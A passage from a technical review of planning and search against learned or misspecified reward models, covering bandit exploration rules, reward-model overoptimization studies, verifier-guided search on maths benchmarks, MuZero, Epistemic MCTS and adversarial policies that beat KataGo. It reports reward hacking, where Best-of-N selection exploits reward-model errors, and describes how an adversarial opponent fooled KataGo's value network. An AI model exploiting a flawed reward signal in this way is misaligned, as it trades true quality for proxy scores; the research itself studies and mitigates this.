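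For problems with more plans and features, Banerjee and Gopalan give an exact test for the robust region. The test finds the weights that exactly fit each set of $d$ plans with independent features. The problem is in the region if and only if the truly best plan ranks first under all of these weights. Every least-squares fit is an average of these exact fits, and if the best plan ranks first under each of them, it also ranks first under their average. With 20 plans and three features, there are at most 1,140 sets to check. The test requires the true reward of every plan, so it can explain why a planner succeeded but can't be used in advance to decide whether to trust the planner's model.

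Banerjee and Gopalan prove regret of order $\sqrt T$ for both epsilon-greedy and LinUCB when the true rewards lie strictly inside the robust region. Epsilon-greedy picks a plan at random with probability $1/\sqrt t$ in trial $t$. As in the well-specified case, these random picks eventually bring every plan's average close to its true reward. The averages then also lie in the robust region, so every greedy choice is correct and only random picks cause regret. In a million trials, there are about 2,000 random picks, half of which go to plan 2. The regret from these picks is about 17,000 when the plans' values are 20 and 3, and about 2,000 when they are 20 and 18.

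Some plans can never have a robust region. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) gives an example with features (3, 4) for the best plan and (5, 6) and (1, 2) for the other two. The best plan's features are the average of the others', so every linear model predicts that its reward is the average of theirs and can never rank it strictly first. LinUCB's bonus does not help, because the best plan's bonus is at most the average of the other two. A linear model that scores answers by length has the same problem if the best answer has medium length, because it can only rank the longest or the shortest first.

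### How the exploration rule shapes the data

With the values in the example reversed, plan 1 is worth 3 and plan 2 is worth 20. The fitted slope lies between 1 and 20, so the model still ranks plan 1 first, even though plan 2 is better by 17.

The epsilon-greedy rule picks plan 2 only at random, about 1,000 times in a million trials, so it loses 16.98 per trial on average. LinUCB loses slightly more, 17 per trial, because it picks plan 1 every time. Its prediction and bonus are both proportional to the feature, so their sum for plan 1 is always three times their sum for plan 2. When plan 1 was worth 20 and plan 2 was worth 3, always picking plan 1 gave LinUCB no regret.

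The two rules collect almost the same data. LinUCB's slope is 1, and the epsilon-greedy slope after a million trials is 1.002, because 1,000 observations of plan 2, with rewards of about 20, carry little weight against 999,000 observations of plan 1. Trying both plans equally often would give a slope of 2.9, and trying only plan 2 would give 20. The predictions change a great deal with the mixture of data, but no mixture ranks the plans correctly.

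In other cases, the model's ranking of the plans depends on the data. Suppose plan 1 is worth −3 and plan 2 is worth 2. A slope of −1 fits plan 1 exactly and a slope of 2 fits plan 2 exactly, and the model ranks plan 1 first if the fitted slope is positive and plan 2 first if it is negative. Trying plan 1 lowers the slope and trying plan 2 raises it, so each trial favours the other plan. Both epsilon-greedy exploration and LinUCB therefore keep switching between the plans. In the long run, the slope stays near zero and plan 1 gets 2/11 of the trials, so the average loss is about 0.91 per trial compared with always choosing plan 2.

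| True values of plans 1 and 2 | Smallest possible largest error | Range of fitted slopes | Plan the model ranks first | Long-run loss per trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 and 3 | 2.75 | 3 to 6.67 | 1 (correct) | 0 |
| 20 and 18 | 8.5 | 6.67 to 18 | 1 (correct) | 0 |
| 3 and 20 | 14.25 | 1 to 20 | 1 (wrong) | about 17 |
| −3 and 2 | 2.25 | −1 to 2 | Depends on the data | about 0.91 |

The last case has the smallest error in the table but still causes linear regret, while an error of 8.5 in the second case causes none.

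Uniform sampling would help in the last case. Equal numbers of trials give a slope of −0.7, so the planner would recommend plan 2 and have a simple regret of zero. But it would have to stop refitting the model once it commits to that plan, because the slope would become positive again as soon as plan 2 had more than 4.5 times as many trials as plan 1.

### Inverse-gap weighting

Inverse-gap weighting is a randomised rule that resembles Boltzmann exploration and has a guarantee under misspecification. Foster and Rakhlin (2020), in *Beyond UCB*, use it in an algorithm called SquareCB, which works with any model class that the planner can fit by regression, including neural networks. The planner predicts a reward $\hat y_i$ for each of $K$ options and finds the option $b$ with the highest prediction. It picks every other option with probability

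$$p_i=\frac{1}{K+\gamma(\hat y_b-\hat y_i)}$$

and otherwise picks $b$. A larger $\gamma$ makes the rule greedier.

These probabilities fall much more slowly than Boltzmann weights as an option's predicted reward drops. With ten options and $\gamma=1{,}000$, the rule picks an option whose prediction trails the leader's by 0.1 with probability 0.9%, and one that trails by 0.5 with probability 0.2%. At a temperature of 0.02, the Boltzmann rule would pick the first option about 0.7% as often as the leader, but the second only once for every 70 billion picks of the leader. Inverse-gap weighting is therefore far more likely to reveal that a very low prediction was wrong.

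Foster and Rakhlin prove that, for rewards between 0 and 1, the expected regret of each trial is at most

$$\frac{2K}{\gamma}+\frac\gamma4\,\mathbb E\big[(\hat y_i-\mu_i)^2\big],$$

where the average is over the option that the planner picks. This holds for any predictions and any true rewards, so the proof does not require the model to be right. A well-specified model's squared error shrinks as the planner learns, which allows a large $\gamma$. If the model is misspecified and its typical error stays at $\varepsilon$, the best choice is $\gamma=\sqrt{8K}/\varepsilon$, and the bound becomes $\varepsilon\sqrt{2K}$ per trial.

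Let $\mathrm{Reg}_{\mathrm{Sq}}$ be the total squared prediction error minus that of the best function in the class. For noisy rewards, Foster and Rakhlin's full bound on the expected regret over $T$ trials is

$$2\sqrt{KT\,\mathrm{Reg}_{\mathrm{Sq}}}+5\varepsilon\sqrt K\,T.$$

For a linear model, $\mathrm{Reg}_{\mathrm{Sq}}$ grows only logarithmically with $T$, but the second term grows linearly. With an error of 0.01, the second term allows a loss per trial of 0.16 for ten options and more than the whole range of rewards for 1,000. The rule is therefore most useful when the planner chooses among few options at a time but uses a complicated model, because a loss of order $\varepsilon\sqrt K$ can then be much smaller than the $\varepsilon\sqrt d$ that linear methods may incur with many plans.

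The best $\gamma$ depends on $\varepsilon$, which the planner usually does not know. According to Vial and colleagues, later work by Foster and others removed the need to know $\varepsilon$, at least for expected regret. *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits* (2021) states the basic bound in the same form, with a misspecification term of order $\varepsilon\sqrt K\,T$.

Inverse-gap weighting reduces the loss in the reversed example but does not correct the ranking. Dividing the rewards by 20 brings them into the required range and makes the smallest possible $\varepsilon$ about 0.71. Foster and Rakhlin's formula then sets $\gamma$ to about 2.8 for long searches. With this $\gamma$, the rule picks plan 2 in about 38% of trials and loses about 10.5 per trial on the original scale, which is less than LinUCB's 17 but more than the 8.5 lost by picking at random.

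### Boltzmann exploration

There seems to be no comparable regret theorem for plain Boltzmann exploration with a misspecified reward model. *Statistical Inference for Misspecified Contextual Bandits* (2025) comes close by proving that the choice probabilities of a Boltzmann rule with a linear model converge if the temperature is high enough, even when the model is wrong. At low temperatures, a small change in the fitted model can greatly change which option the planner tries, and the resulting data can change the model again.

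A planner can converge and still choose badly. In the reversed example, a Boltzmann rule with a temperature of 1 ends up picking plan 2 about 8% of the time, so it loses about 15.6 per trial. At any temperature, it picks plan 2 less than half the time, because the fitted slope is always positive.

*Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) adds an upper-confidence bonus to the predicted rewards before drawing from the Boltzmann distribution. Its objective also includes a KL penalty, so the best policy is random. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (2026) notes that, if predicted rewards lie between 0 and 1 and $\eta$ is the inverse temperature, the Boltzmann rule gives each plan at least $e^{-\eta}$ times its base probability, or 0.7% of it at $\eta=5$. The planner therefore keeps collecting some data on every plan, but a misspecified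 model may still be unable to use that data.

Research on policy gradients, which adjust the weights of a Boltzmann policy directly instead of first fitting a reward model, also finds that ranking matters more than accuracy. *Ordering-based Conditions for Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) studies policies with linear features over a finite set of plans. It proves that natural policy gradient, a standard method, converges to the best plan exactly when the linear function closest to the true rewards ranks that plan first. In the two-plan example, the closest function is the one fitted to equal numbers of trials of each plan. Natural policy gradient therefore finds the best plan when the values are −3 and 2, where LinUCB keeps switching, but fails when they are 3 and 20.

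## Experiments with language models where answers can be checked

To measure how much true reward a planner loses by relying on a learned reward model, experimenters need a check that the planner has no access to. Mathematics problems with known answers make this easy, because experimenters can compare the planner's final answer with the correct one. They never give the planner the result, so this is fixed-model search, and accuracy can fall while the learned model's scores keep rising.

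### More draws from the same language model

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first systematic measurement of this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Their prompts were general instructions without a single right answer, so they used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human judgement. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses with the gold model and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of the labels. They then used best-of-N to select responses by a smaller model's score and treated the gold model's score as the true reward.

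They measured the amount of search by $d$, the square root of the KL divergence between Best-of-N and the base distribution, using the formula $d^2=\ln N-(N-1)/N$. The gold score, relative to the base model's average, followed the curve

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d).$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the initial gain and $\beta$ the later loss, and the gold score peaks at $d=\alpha/(2\beta)$. If $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.25$, the peak is near N = 150, one standard deviation above the base average, and the score falls to 0.66 standard deviations above it at N = 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 draws and then confirmed it with up to 60,000. Larger reward models gave higher gold scores. A larger language model gained less from the search, but its gold score peaked at almost the same $d$.

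The measured decline is far slower than the theoretical worst case. For large $N$, the loss $\beta d^2$ grows like $\ln N$, whereas the error term in the Best-of-N regret bound grows like $\sqrt N$. But if the true rewards and the errors were independent and normally distributed, there would be no decline. A higher score would always mean a higher expected true reward, though the increase would be smaller than the score suggests. At least one of these assumptions must therefore be false.

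More training data raises the peak, but slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and smaller reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each reward model, they found the N with the highest average gold score on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each. This peak rose almost linearly with $\sqrt{\ln M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 increases $\sqrt{\ln M}$ only from 2.5 to 3.6.

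For the smallest reward model, a line in $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak and a line in $\ln M$ explained 99.0%, so the two fitted almost equally well. For the larger reward models, $\sqrt{\ln M}$ fitted significantly better.

Aouad and colleagues derive the slow growth from a simple model in which every response has an independent, normally distributed reward. A set of $M$ comparisons involves at most $2M$ responses and gives no information about the others. The best of $m$ such rewards is about $\sqrt{2\ln m}$ standard deviations above the mean, so the gain is at most of order $\sqrt{\ln M}$. The theory represents generalisation only crudely, by letting different prompts share some responses.

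In the part of this theory that constructs a good planner, the scores are the best possible estimates given the data. With such scores, more search eventually stops helping but never does harm. The declines that Gao and colleagues measured must therefore come from scores that are not the best possible estimates, either because the reward model is misspecified or because its training does not discount poorly supported scores enough. Neither experiment distinguishes between these causes.

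### Pessimistic selection

Huang and colleagues tested Best-of-N and their algorithm InferenceTimePessimism on questions with known answers. The questions came from GSM8K (grade-school mathematics), MATH (harder competition problems), and the college mathematics and chemistry sections of MMLU, a multiple-choice test. The language models had 2 to 7 billion parameters and the reward models 1.4 to 8 billion. For each question, Huang and colleagues generated about 20,000 answers and repeatedly drew smaller samples from them.

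The weakest reward model, OASST, led to clear reward hacking. On GSM8K, the accuracy of Best-of-N rose and then fell as the number of draws, N, grew. At 8,192 draws, it was below the accuracy of a single draw for Phi-3-Mini, Phi-3-Small, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 3B. With better reward models, accuracy sometimes rose over the whole range of N. Under InferenceTimePessimism, accuracy hardly ever fell as N grew.

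The table shows some of the changes in accuracy from using up to 8,192 draws, relative to a single draw. A change of +100% would mean twice the accuracy.

| Language model and task | Reward model | Best-of-N | InferenceTimePessimism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini, GSM8K | OASST (1.4B) | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| Mistral 7B, GSM8K | OASST (1.4B) | −12.1% | +4.2% |
| Mistral 7B, MATH | OASST (1.4B) | −20.1% | +10.3% |
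| Mistral 7B, GSM8K | Llama-RM (3B) | +58.3% | +57.3% |
| Mistral 7B, GSM8K | ArmoRM (8B) | +63.7% | +53.2% |

This comparison favours pessimism because Huang and colleagues tuned the penalty strength $\beta$ for each case but kept N at the same large value. When they tuned N as well, Best-of-N did about as well as InferenceTimePessimism, as their theory predicts for answers that are either right or wrong. The experiments do not test answers that differ in quality by degrees, where pessimism should have a clear advantage.

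The last row shows that caution can reduce the gain when the reward model is good. InferenceTimePessimism lost about ten percentage points of the gain, with standard errors just under two points. A smaller $\beta$ than those tested might have narrowed the gap, because the rule approaches Best-of-N as $\beta$ shrinks.

### Guided search against repeated sampling

A process verifier can guide a solution from the first step, but it can also cause the planner to discard every good partial solution. Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared guided beam search with repeated sampling, in which the language model writes several independent solutions. They tested two 7-billion-parameter models, Mistral and DeepSeekMath, on GSM8K and MATH.

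At each step, the beam search generates eight continuations of each unfinished solution and keeps the highest-scoring eighth of all the continuations. One type of verifier, the outcome-supervised value model (OVM), predicts whether a partial solution will lead to a correct answer. The other, the process-supervised reward model (PRM), predicts whether the solution's steps are correct.

Yu and colleagues measured the share of problems for which at least one finished solution was correct. They call this share coverage, which differs from the base distribution's coverage in the theorems. The table shows the lead of guided search with DeepSeekMath over repeated sampling on MATH, in percentage points, with negative values where guided search was behind. For the held-out levels, the training data contained no problems of the level tested.

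| Difficulty | OVM, 1 solution | OVM, 32 solutions | PRM, 1 solution | PRM, 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 11.6 | −3.1 | 8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 2 | 23.0 | −6.0 | 18.9 | −24.4 |
| Level 3 | 21.3 | −15.6 | 12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 4 | 17.7 | −19.3 | 13.5 | −43.8 |
| Level 5 | 7.0 | −23.9 | 2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 4, held out | 14.1 | −25.8 | 8.1 | −46.1 |
| Level 5, held out | 1.2 | −32.8 | 5.0 | −39.1 |

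Guided search beat repeated sampling at every MATH difficulty level when each method produced one solution, but trailed at every level with 32. On MATH as a whole, repeated sampling overtook OVM-guided search at four solutions. On GSM8K, guided search trailed by less at 32 solutions, by about 10 points with the OVM and 5 with the PRM. PRM-guided search may have trailed by more on MATH partly because of the PRM's training data, which Yu and colleagues describe as noisy, with some labels missing.

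Beam search used more computation than repeated sampling because, for each finished solution, it generates eight candidates per step instead of one. This extra computation explains part of its early lead. With 32 solutions, beam search did worse than repeated sampling even though it generated roughly eight times as much text.

Counting a problem as solved if any of 32 solutions is correct also favours methods that produce varied solutions. Independent solutions can differ from the first step onward, while all 32 solutions from a beam search may share the same early step. The measure suits a planner with a proof checker, because the planner needs only one correct solution. A planner without a checker has to choose one of the 32, and Yu and colleagues did not measure how often it would choose correctly.

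They traced most failures to selection. They counted a partial solution as valid if any of its sampled completions was correct, using 4 completions on GSM8K and 16 on MATH. In OVM-guided searches that kept 8 of 64 candidates, 77% to 89% of failures occurred because the planner dropped every valid candidate at some step. In the remaining failures, the language model wrote no valid candidate at some step. Better scores would not prevent all the selection failures, because a partial solution counts as valid even if only one completion in 16 is correct.

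Generating up to 256 candidates at the first step gave more problems at least one valid candidate, but the planner's chance of keeping a valid one rose only slightly, levelled off or fell. As with Best-of-N, a larger set is more likely to contain both good candidates and overrated ones.

### Greedy and Boltzmann selection

Yu and colleagues also tested the Boltzmann rule in place of greedy selection, which is the most direct comparison of the two in these experiments. They again kept 8 of 64 candidates and measured how often at least one of the 8 was valid. The table shows the improvement over greedy selection, in percentage points, for DeepSeekMath with the OVM.

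| Problems | Temperature 0.1 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1.6 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| MATH | 2.8 | 5.4 | 6.1 |
| Level 4, held out | 8.7 | 11.8 | 11.2 |
| Level 5, held out | 5.3 | 10.3 | 11.2 |

The OVM estimates a probability, so its scores lie roughly between 0 and 1. At a temperature of 10, the best candidate has at most about 1.1 times the weight of the worst, which makes selection almost uniformly random. This near-random selection kept a valid candidate more often than greedy selection did. For example, if a quarter of the candidates are valid, eight random picks include at least one of them about 90% of the time, whereas the eight highest-scoring candidates may all contain the same mistake.

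These gains might not carry over to final answers, because Yu and colleagues measured single selection steps. Uniform choice leaves the average share of valid candidates unchanged, so it does not guide the search. A useful verifier should increase that share from step to step. Yu and colleagues also completed each candidate once and scored the finished solution with the same verifier. Selecting by this score alone improved on greedy selection by 1.7 to 6.0 points, which suggests that the verifier scores finished solutions more accurately than partial ones.

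Puri, Sudalairaj and colleagues (2025), in *Rollout Roulette*, applied random selection throughout the search. Their method, particle filtering, keeps a fixed number of partial solutions. After each step, it draws a new set from the current one, with replacement, using Boltzmann weights at a temperature of 1. Promising solutions tend to appear several times and weak ones to disappear.

If the scores lie between 0 and 1, one partial solution has at most 2.7 times the weight of another at each step. These differences compound, so a lead of 0.5 at each of ten steps gives a partial solution about 150 times as many expected copies. Like VGB, particle filtering samples from a target distribution instead of looking for the highest score, but unlike VGB, it cannot delete a step and try again.

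The table shows accuracy on 500 MATH problems with a budget of 64 solutions. All three search methods used the same 7-billion-parameter verifier. DVTS runs beam searches in several separate subtrees.

| Language model | Single greedy answer | Best-of-N | DVTS | Particle filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 26.8% | 46.6% | 52.8% | 59.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.9% | 58.6% | 65.7% | 74.4% |
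| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 70.0% | 82.6% | 83.4% | 85.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 79.6% | 83.0% | 85.4% | 87.0% |

Particle filtering had the highest accuracy with every language model. Its lead over DVTS was 6.8 and 8.7 points with the Llama models but only 2.0 and 1.6 points with the Qwen models. A lead of 1.6 points is eight problems out of 500, which could be due to chance. Puri and colleagues also used 30 problems from AIME, a harder mathematics competition. The best Qwen model solved 23.3% of them with particle filtering and 20.0% with DVTS, a difference of one problem.

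More particles bring the method closer to a distribution that depends on the verifier's scores, including its errors, so the protection comes from the mild weights rather than the number of samples. Aouad and colleagues also applied the Boltzmann rule to all 8,192 responses per prompt. The peak gold score grew with the training data in a curve of the same shape as under Best-of-N, but they did not compare which rule reached the higher score.

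### Monte Carlo tree search and its cost

Monte Carlo tree search typically uses an upper-confidence rule to decide which partial solution to continue. *Don't Get Lost in the Trees* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) compared it with simpler methods, using language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and learned verifiers. Weighted voting adds up the scores of all solutions that give the same answer. Best-first search always continues the highest-scoring partial solution, and an A*-style search does the same but limits how many continuations it writes.

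| Method | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K tokens | MATH accuracy | MATH tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single greedy answer | 65.7% | 80 | 30.2% | 250 |
| Best-of-N | 81.9% | 830 | 35.2% | 2,440 |
| Weighted voting | 81.7% | 830 | 37.2% | 2,440 |
| A*-style search | 81.8% | 550 | 37.2% | 2,680 |
| Beam search | 82.8% | 1,550 | 37.8% | 6,500 |
| Best-first search | 82.4% | 2,470 | 38.2% | 6,510 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 83.8% | 10,700 | 37.4% | 59,000 |

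(Tokens are averages per problem.)

On GSM8K, Monte Carlo tree search used 13 times as many tokens as Best-of-N and scored 1.9 points higher. On 500 MATH problems, it used 24 times as many tokens as weighted voting and solved one more problem. Wei and colleagues report that tree search often improves on greedy decoding by 10% to 40% where answers are easy to verify, but greedy decoding is a weak baseline because it produces only one solution. In the GSM8K test, Best-of-N achieved about 90% of Monte Carlo tree search's improvement over greedy decoding.

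The convergence theorems for tree search guarantee little for searches this short. According to Wei and colleagues, mathematical searches typically use 16 to 128 trials, but some of the exploration bonuses with proven convergence stay larger than the whole reward range for billions of visits.

Planners use some of their computation to explore the same idea repeatedly. A language model can write "3+4=7" and "4+3=7" as separate steps, and the planner treats them as different options. When Wang and colleagues merged steps with the same meaning, Monte Carlo tree search on GSM8K needed only 3,030 tokens per problem, and its accuracy rose to 84.5%.

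Inconsistent scores also misdirected the search. Verifiers gave very different scores to correct solutions of the same problem, especially when the problem was hard, so a planner could jump between branches and leave good solutions unfinished. Wang and colleagues trained verifiers on smoother targets and averaged the scores of several verifiers. Together, these changes raised the GSM8K accuracy of the four tree searches by 1.6 to 2.3 points, about as much as the 2.0-point gap between the best and worst of the four.

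### Rules for an unlimited number of answers

A language model can always write another answer, so a planner cannot try every option once, as UCB1 requires. It can instead learn about an option from similar ones. *Exploration-Driven Optimization for Test-Time Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) describes a tree search with an upper-confidence rule that, like LinUCB, predicts a partial solution's reward as a linear function of its features, which come from a numerical representation of the text. If the search relies on a learned reward model, the linear function can fit that model's scores poorly, and the scores can also differ from the true reward.

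Another solution is Thompson sampling, in which the planner keeps a probability distribution for each option's value, draws one number from each distribution and chooses the option with the highest number. The draw for an uncertain option is sometimes the highest, so the planner continues to explore such options. Misaki, Inoue and colleagues (2025), in *Wider or Deeper?*, used this rule to decide between improving an existing answer and writing a new one. They estimated the value of a new answer from the scores of earlier answers, which standard upper-confidence tree search cannot do.

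The experiments tested a new planner on programming problems with two large language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. The planner scored programs by the share of public tests they passed, while separate hidden tests supplied the true reward. With GPT-4o and 128 calls per problem, all versions of the planner solved more problems than repeated sampling or tree search with UCT. With DeepSeek-V3, the methods performed similarly with budgets of up to 64 calls, after which the new planner improved faster.

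The two planners differed in more than their exploration rule, so this result does not show that Thompson sampling is better than an upper-confidence rule. The UCT planner always generated five new answers at a time, while the other could generate any number. The scores also came from public tests rather than a learned model. A program can pass these tests and still fail the hidden ones, but it cannot score well merely by looking convincing.

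### Model sizes and kinds of task

Almost all the experiments with learned scores used small language models.

| Experiment | Date | Language models | What guided the search | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | October 2022 | 1.2B and 6B | Reward models, 3M to 3B | 6B reward model |
| Yu and colleagues | February 2025 | 7B | Verifiers, 7B | Known answers |
| Wang and colleagues | February 2025 | 7B and 8B | Learned verifiers | Known answers |
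| Puri and colleagues | February 2025 | 1B to 8B | Verifier, 7B | Known answers |
| Huang and colleagues | March 2025 | 2B to 7B | Reward models, 1.4B to 8B | Known answers |
| Misaki and colleagues | March 2025 | GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 | Public tests or validation scores | Hidden tests |
| Aouad and colleagues | September 2026 | 4B | Reward models, 0.6B to 4B | 70B reward model |

None of these language models was among the strongest at the end of 2026, and the searches with the two largest used no learned scores. The experiments therefore do not show whether a much stronger language model would write wrong solutions that are harder for a verifier to recognise. Gao and colleagues found almost the same gap between predicted and actual reward for 1.2B and 6B models, but that is a narrow range of sizes. Particle filtering had a small lead with the Qwen models. The selection rule may matter less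 for better language models, or the problems may have been too easy for them, since guided search generally fell further behind on harder problems in the tests by Yu and colleagues.

Checking only the final number also misses faulty reasoning that ends in the right answer, so a planner could select increasingly bad arguments without losing accuracy. Huang and colleagues suggest grading whole proofs, which would detect these errors and also test pessimism on answers that vary in quality rather than being simply right or wrong.

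A planner that can check its answers has less need for a reward model. Reward models matter most for tasks such as giving advice, where no exact check exists. For these tasks, experimenters can treat a larger reward model as the true reward, as Gao et al. and Aouad et al. did, but this test cannot detect errors that the larger model shares with the one being tested.

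## Experiments and matches with game-playing and robot planners

When a planner adds a sentence to a text, the resulting text is known exactly. The result of a robot's movement is less certain, so a robot's planner often relies on a dynamics model, which predicts the next situation from the current one and an action. Planners for games and robots may also use a learned reward or a learned value network, which estimates how an unfinished plan will turn out.

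| Planner | Next situation | Reward | Value of an unfinished plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, a Go program | Exact rules | Exact result at the end of the game | Learned |
| MuZero, for board and video games | Learned | Learned | Learned |
| AlphaZero with Epistemic MCTS, in the Deep Sea test | Exact | Learned | Learned |
| A simulated robot avoiding obstacles | Learned | Fixed formula | Not used |

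A robot can discover an error in its dynamics model by watching what happens, but an error in its reward model stays hidden until someone measures the true reward. Suppose the robot pushes a cup across a table. If the dynamics model wrongly predicts that the cup will stop at the edge, a correct reward function gives a high score to a plan that breaks the cup, and the robot can then see the cup fall. A wrong reward model could give the plan the same high score even if the planner correctly predicted the fall. The transfer inequality covers both cases because it only concerns the plan's total score.

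### MuZero's learned model

DeepMind's MuZero (2020) matched AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi while searching with a learned model instead of the rules. It encodes the current situation as a list of numbers. A learned function takes this list and an action and predicts the reward and the next list. Another function uses that next list to predict the value and the promising actions. Training compares these predictions with real rewards, later results and earlier search choices, but doesn't require the numbers to describe the actual board or screen.

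In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues tested how well MuZero's learned model evaluates plans. They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole (balancing a pole), 30 on a version of Lunar Lander without randomness, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. For many action sequences, they compared the model's predicted total reward with the total in the real game. The difference combines errors in the learned dynamics with errors in the learned reward.

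Short-range predictions were highly accurate for the agent's own way of playing, but errors grew with the number of steps and were larger for action sequences the agent was less likely to choose. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training gave very inaccurate evaluations of the policies the same agents learned later. A planner using such a model may reach a better plan during its search but fail to identify it as better.

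MuZero's search usually avoids plans with a low probability under its policy network, because its exploration bonus, like AlphaZero's, is proportional to the probability the network gives each action. After 100 visits to a node, an untried action has a bonus of about 0.13 if its probability is 1%, and 3.1 if it is one of four equally likely actions. He and colleagues removed this guidance by giving all actions the same probability, which they call free search. To isolate the model's contribution, they also replaced the value network with random play inside the model, and they ran the same searches with the true game in place of the model for comparison.

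In Cart Pole, free search with the learned model worked to some extent, but much less well than with the true game. In Lunar Lander and Breakout, it failed completely. When the policy network guided the search again, searching the learned model gave better results than the network alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, though the improvement was smaller than with the true game. In Breakout, it never did better than the network alone.

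In Cart Pole, the model's prediction errors were larger for plans simulated by free search than for those simulated with the policy network's guidance. This supports the explanation that free search reaches plans the model predicts badly. The network therefore has a similar effect to the chi-squared penalty for leaving the base distribution, although its purpose was to speed up the search. It gives no guarantee, because a high enough predicted value can still outweigh a small bonus. The findings apply only to MuZero's way of training a model. Models that must also reconstruct the screen, for example, might generalise better.

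### Epistemic MCTS

A planner that observes true outcomes may want to try plans that its model predicts badly, because it can learn from them. Oren, Spaan and colleagues (2022), in *Epistemic Monte Carlo Tree Search*, change tree search so that it looks for such plans. Their method, Epistemic MCTS, estimates epistemic uncertainty, the uncertainty that comes from having too little data. Each new node gets a variance for its learned reward, based on how unfamiliar the situation is, and a variance for its learned value. The planner then passes the variance up the tree together with the value:

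$$u_k=u^{\text{reward}}_k+\gamma^2u_{k+1},$$

where $u_k$ is the variance of the return from step $k$ onwards and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Suppose a path has two rewards with standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.2 and a final value with a standard deviation of 0.5. Without discounting, the total variance is $0.01+0.04+0.25=0.30$, so the standard deviation at the top is about 0.55.

At each node, the planner picks the action with the highest value of

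$$\bar X_a+\beta\,\bar\sigma_a+c\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{s_a}},$$

where $\bar\sigma_a$ is the average standard deviation over the simulated trials of action $a$, and $\beta$ sets how much the planner seeks uncertainty. The last term is UCT's usual bonus, which shrinks as the planner simulates the action more often. The new bonus does not. If 100 trials of an action each have a standard deviation of 0.55, averaging independent errors would reduce it to 0.055. But the trials all use the same learned model and may repeat the same error, so $\bar\sigma_a$ stays at 0.55. Only new data from the real environment can reduce it.

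Oren and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the true value of an action under the best policy is at most

$$\max_\pi\Big(\hat Q^\pi+\frac{1}{\sqrt\delta}\,\sigma^\pi\Big),$$

where $\hat Q^\pi$ is the value that the learned reward model predicts for policy $\pi$ and $\sigma^\pi$ is its standard deviation. For 95% confidence, the planner multiplies the standard deviation by about 4.5. The proof assumes that the reward estimates are unbiased. A misspecified reward model breaks this assumption, because its estimates can settle on a wrong value while their variance shrinks.

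The experiments compared AlphaZero and MuZero agents with and without Epistemic MCTS. In one test, the agent had to write programs in SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, so a program is a sequence of memory addresses. The agent received a reward of 1 if its program passed a set of test cases and 0 otherwise. The harder task was to output the input unchanged. Its known solution has six addresses with 16 options each, so there are about 17 million possible sequences of that length. AlphaZero with Epistemic MCTS found a correct program in far fewer attempts than ordinary AlphaZero. It was fastest when it measured unfamiliarity by what a program did to its input and output, ignoring the rest of the program's state.

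The other test, Deep Sea, is a grid in which the agent moves down one row at a time, to the left or the right. The only large reward is in the bottom right corner, and every move towards it carries a small penalty. On a grid of size 40, random moves reach the goal about once in a trillion attempts. Ordinary AlphaZero failed at every size, except in one run on the smallest grid, where the initial data happened to include a success. Agents with Epistemic MCTS solved the task, and the number of attempts they needed grew more slowly than exponentially with grid size. Tracking uncertainty inside the search also mattered, as a version of MuZero that used uncertainty to choose its actions but not during the search solved size 40 in two of five runs and size 50 in none.

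These successes depended on the agent seeing what happened after it tried an uncertain plan. Suppose a planner predicts a value of 0.6 for plan A, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and 0.5 for plan B, with a standard deviation of 0.3. The prediction for A is correct, but B is really worth 0.2. With $\beta=1$, B scores 0.8 and A scores 0.65, so the planner tries B. If it observes the outcome, it loses 0.4 once or a few times and then switches to A. In fixed-model search, it would choose B every time, because nothing would reduce its uncertainty about B.

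A negative $\beta$ turns the bonus into a penalty. At $\beta=-1$, A scores 0.55 and B scores 0.2. Oren and colleagues suggest using a penalty for learning from fixed data, but they tested only the exploratory version. When they evaluated their SUBLEQ agents, they left the bonus out and chose actions by predicted value.

### Attacks on KataGo

Matches against KataGo show how a strong planner performs when an opponent looks for errors in its value estimates. KataGo has the rules of Go built in and can score a finished game exactly, but it relies on a value network for unfinished games. The network doesn't change during a match, so KataGo is searching with a fixed model and true rewards at terminal leaves.

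Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained opponents to beat KataGo. Each opponent played against a frozen copy of KataGo and could query its network to predict its moves. The first opponent won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, by getting it to pass too early. A simple rule about when to pass stopped this attack completely.

The researchers then trained an opponent against the protected version, using 14% of the computation that went into training KataGo. This opponent lets KataGo build a large group of stones in a ring and then captures the whole group. It loses to human amateurs, so it does not win by playing Go well. KataGo's predicted chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game and collapsed late, often one move before the capture. A Go expert on the team learned the trick from the game records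 and beat KataGo at 100,000 visits per move without a computer's help. (Visits are the number of search trials.)

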